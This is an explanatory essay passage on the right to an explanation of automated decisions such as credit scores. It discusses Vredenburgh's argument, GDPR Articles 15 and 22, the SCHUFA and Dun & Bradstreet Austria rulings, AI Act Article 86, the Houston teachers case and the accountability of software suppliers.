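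Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts instead from what someone like Nadia needs. She argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to speak up for their interests and pursue them within an institution's rules. They need some say in the rules, and they need to be able to plan around them and challenge mistakes and unfairness. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., where the city used a complex, secret model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

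Vredenburgh applies the right only to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. This helps distinguish Nadia from the disappointed bidder. He can bid for another house, whose owner will have her own preferences, but the next bank Nadia tries may well use the same credit score.

Vredenburgh considers the objection that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide than an explanation. The example is Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US agency that enforces job discrimination law. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to make of it without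 hearing why the employers thought the test was relevant. That seems right, but a lawyer made the difference for Behm, so the case supports free expert help, which Vredenburgh also wants people to have, at least as strongly as it supports explanations.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no such right, and rejects several versions of the right, including one based on public reason. Even if that is correct as moral philosophy, legislators can still create a legal right to an explanation because it is useful, as they have in Europe.

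### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It protects people whose personal data an organisation uses, whether or not the organisation acts on their behalf. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller", and it owes those people certain duties.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if the law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

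Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision itself. That appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides judges but is not binding by itself. Three Oxford researchers, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, therefore argued in 2016 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation.

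### When a score is a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who was making the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA about her data. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

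The CJEU said that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Calculating a score can meet all three conditions. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the applicant's score is low. The CJEU held that when the score plays "a determining role" in this way, the agency's calculation is itself the decision.

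The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making the decision, the agency would have no duty under Article 15 to explain its logic. The lender might have that duty but generally couldn't fulfil it, because it didn't know how the agency had produced the score. The woman could then have been sent from one to the other without getting an explanation. The housing minister in *Lavender* created a similar gap when he let his colleague's objection decide the gravel company's appeal.

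Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. However, the ruling covers only lenders that rely heavily on the score. If a loan officer seriously weighs the score against payslips and bank statements, perhaps neither she nor the agency is making a solely automated decision. Nadia may then lose her rights under Article 22, and it also becomes harder to see what the score contributed.

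### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

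An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again. An expert advised that she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation, because they can't contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't fulfil this duty, and the controller can't plead that the system is too complicated to explain. The court suggested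 it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it showed her differed from the one used to refuse her the contract.

The word "actually" means that the company must give a faithful explanation, not just a plausible defence. But CK could not easily verify a short explanation in plain language, whereas she could have given the formula to an expert to check. The Court's approach to trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

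This is a sensible compromise, since the judge or authority can question the company on CK's behalf, but it is slow. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

A person may also make the final decision after reading a system's recommendation. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers such decisions when they involve the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it has damaged her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand an explanation from the "deployer", the Act's word for the operator. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision".

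It is uncertain whether she can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the list of provisions with other start dates, and Article 86 is not on it, so the article has formally applied since August.

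But the list does include the part of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. The National Law Review reports that the date for systems in Annex III, which include those that assess credit and job applicants, has moved to 2 December 2027. If the bank refused Nadia this month, she could argue that Annex III already names credit assessment. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The bank probably has the better argument, because Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, not just listed ones, but no court appears to have settled the point. Until one does, or until December 2027, she would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

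### The Houston teachers

American law has no general equivalent of these rights, though Vredenburgh notes that lenders there must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The Houston teachers whom Kun describes had to rely on the Constitution, which forbids government bodies to take someone's property without due process of law. A job can count as property for a teacher with a contract.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge considered teacher scores that the district had bought from the software company SAS. The district did not check the scores. The teachers had no way to check them, and even their expert, who had limited access to the company's software, could not reproduce one. The district also said that it could not simply correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis,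 which might change everyone else's scores.

The judge let the due process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. He dismissed a separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use, since the Constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods. The teachers were therefore entitled to check the calculation, but not to a better method of judging teachers. Later that year the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores if they could not be verified.

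Teachers are the district's agents, so they normally explain their work to the district. Once the district judged them by a score, it owed them an explanation too.

The two legal systems also treat secrets differently. In CK's case, a court or authority could look at the secret and decide how much of it she should see. The Houston judge thought SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. His solution is simpler and gives the buyer a strong reason to choose software it can explain. But it would not help Nadia, because constitutional due process restrains governments, not private banks.

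### Kinds of explanation

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a whole system works, from local ones, which explain a single decision. How much detail people need depends on what they have to do with it. If a partly self-driving car fails to notice a cyclist, the driver needs to know only that she must brake. An engineer investigating a crash needs a full record of what the car detected and how it responded.

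Suppose that Nadia's bank uses this invented formula and lends only to people who score at least 420:

Score = 500 + 5 × (years at current address, up to 10) − 40 × (missed payments in the past two years) − (percentage of card limit in use)

Nadia has lived at her address for two years, has one missed payment on record, and owes €4,000 on a card with a €5,000 limit, or 80% of the limit. Her score is 500 + 10 − 40 − 80 = 390, so she falls short by 30 points.

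| Kind of explanation | What the bank could tell her |
|---|---|
| General logic | We look at how long you have lived at your address, missed payments and card use |
| Main factors | Your card use counted most against you, followed by the missed payment |
| What would have changed the result | We would have lent to you if you had used 50% of your card limit, or had no missed payments |
| Justification | These things predict whether people repay, and it is fair to take them into account |

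Knowing a system's general logic can be enough to expose a mistake that affects many people. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it treated seasonal workers as if they had earned money in months when they had no work. Campaigners publicised the method, and people could then challenge their debts without learning anything more about their own cases.

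The main factors depend on whom the bank compares Nadia with. A typical successful applicant might have six years at one address, no missed payments and 30% card use, which gives a score of 500. Compared with that person, Nadia loses 50 points for card use, 40 for the missed payment and 20 for her address. If the typical applicant's card use were 50%, she would lose only 30 points for card use, and the missed payment would become the main factor. Both lists would be accurate, so the bank should tell her which comparison it used.

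The third kind of explanation gives Nadia something to act on. She can pay off €1,500 to bring her card use down to 50%, which would give her exactly 420. If the missed payment belongs to a previous tenant with a similar name, she can have it removed, and her score will rise to 430. The bank could also truthfully say that it would have lent to her if she had lived at her address for eight years, but that wouldn't help her for another six. Often any one of several changes would reverse a decision, so a bank that mentions only one can steer her away from a record she might have disputed.

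She could also persuade the card company to raise her limit to €8,000. Her €4,000 debt would then be 50% of the limit, and she would pass without repaying anything. Vredenburgh wants institutions to explain what generally causes people to repay loans, not just what would raise a score, partly because such explanations give people less encouragement to game the system.

With a complex model, the bank can't read off the points, but it can change one detail at a time and rerun the application, or use a simpler model that approximates the original. Vredenburgh accepts that such approximations can be inaccurate and give people a false sense of understanding. When a high-stakes system distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque methods that leave people unable to learn how to comply with the rules. She would allow vaguer explanations for a benefit such as a job, partly because a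 single employer's decision usually matters less.

### Description and justification

The first three rows of the table describe how the bank reached 390, but they don't explain why 390 should be too low or why Nadia's address should matter. To justify counting card use, the bank might show that 12 in 100 past borrowers who used 80% of their limit fell behind with payments, compared with 4 in 100 who used 30%. It would still have to defend the pass mark and explain why it is fair to take points from someone who has moved house for work.

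An accurate description of a decision can even show that it was wrong. If the council wrote to the old man, "We would have paid you if your surname had not been Polish," it would accurately and concisely tell him what would have changed the result, but nobody could defend a refusal on that ground.

European law mostly guarantees people a description of how a decision was made. A controller can describe the procedure and principles it actually applied even if they are bad, and a deployer can state the main elements of a decision without showing that they were good reasons. Nadia can use the description to contest the decision under Article 22, but the article does not expressly require the bank to defend its scoring rules. Vredenburgh thinks that to hold an institution to account, people also need to hear the main reasons in favour of its rules and why it was right to apply them. This is closer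 to what Helen expected from Paul, but few people can make an institution provide it.

### When the designer answers to nobody

Suppose the bank explains and defends the formula to Nadia as well as it can. The supplier may still have designed the software to maximise profit from late fees, and the bank may not know this. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a similar problem in government. They argue that if the public can demand answers from the officials who use a system but not from the developer whose goals it serves, the officials are answerable only in form.

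In one of the paper's examples, a human resources employee ranks candidates with software that is unsuitable for the job. Nobody has trained her properly, and her managers encourage her to use the software every time. If a rejected candidate asks why, she can honestly say she thought it was the fairest method available. But that answer is unsatisfactory, and the people who could give a better one have no obligation to him.

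The objection applies even when the designer has good intentions. Loi and Spielkamp also imagine a software company whose chief executive has better moral and economic principles than the government and builds them into the system. Citizens are better off as a result, but they are still not governing themselves, because nobody they elected chose those principles or can explain them.

The SCHUFA judgment is a partial remedy, since it makes the company that calculates the score answer directly to the person. But Article 15 binds only controllers, so a supplier that sells software to the bank and never handles Nadia's data will usually owe her nothing under it.

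Auditors can find out more. Loi and Spielkamp propose giving an outside party the right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, backed by a penalty that a court could impose for refusing. Lindberg's ombudsman has much the same power. An auditor can examine trade secrets without publishing them, and compare thousands of cases to find a pattern that no single applicant could see, such as the one with Polish surnames. But Nadia may learn nothing about her own application from the auditor's report, and an auditor whom the supplier chooses and pays has a reason to avoid awkward questions. After studying 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector, Loi and Spielkamp concluded that the debate needed more clarity about the purpose of auditors and what they are entitled to know.

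Vredenburgh's free experts would help with a different part of the problem. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which form was missing. An expert who advises many applicants could explain such notices and might also spot recurring problems. But she can't explain a supplier's goals unless somebody has the right to ask about them.

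The buyer is often in the best position to question the supplier. Before signing a contract, the bank or council can require the supplier to disclose the system's aim, admit auditors, and change the aim on request. The buyer can then defend that aim as its own choice, and would have no excuse for not knowing it. A large bank may be able to insist on these terms, but a small council probably can't, so legislators may have to impose them on suppliers.
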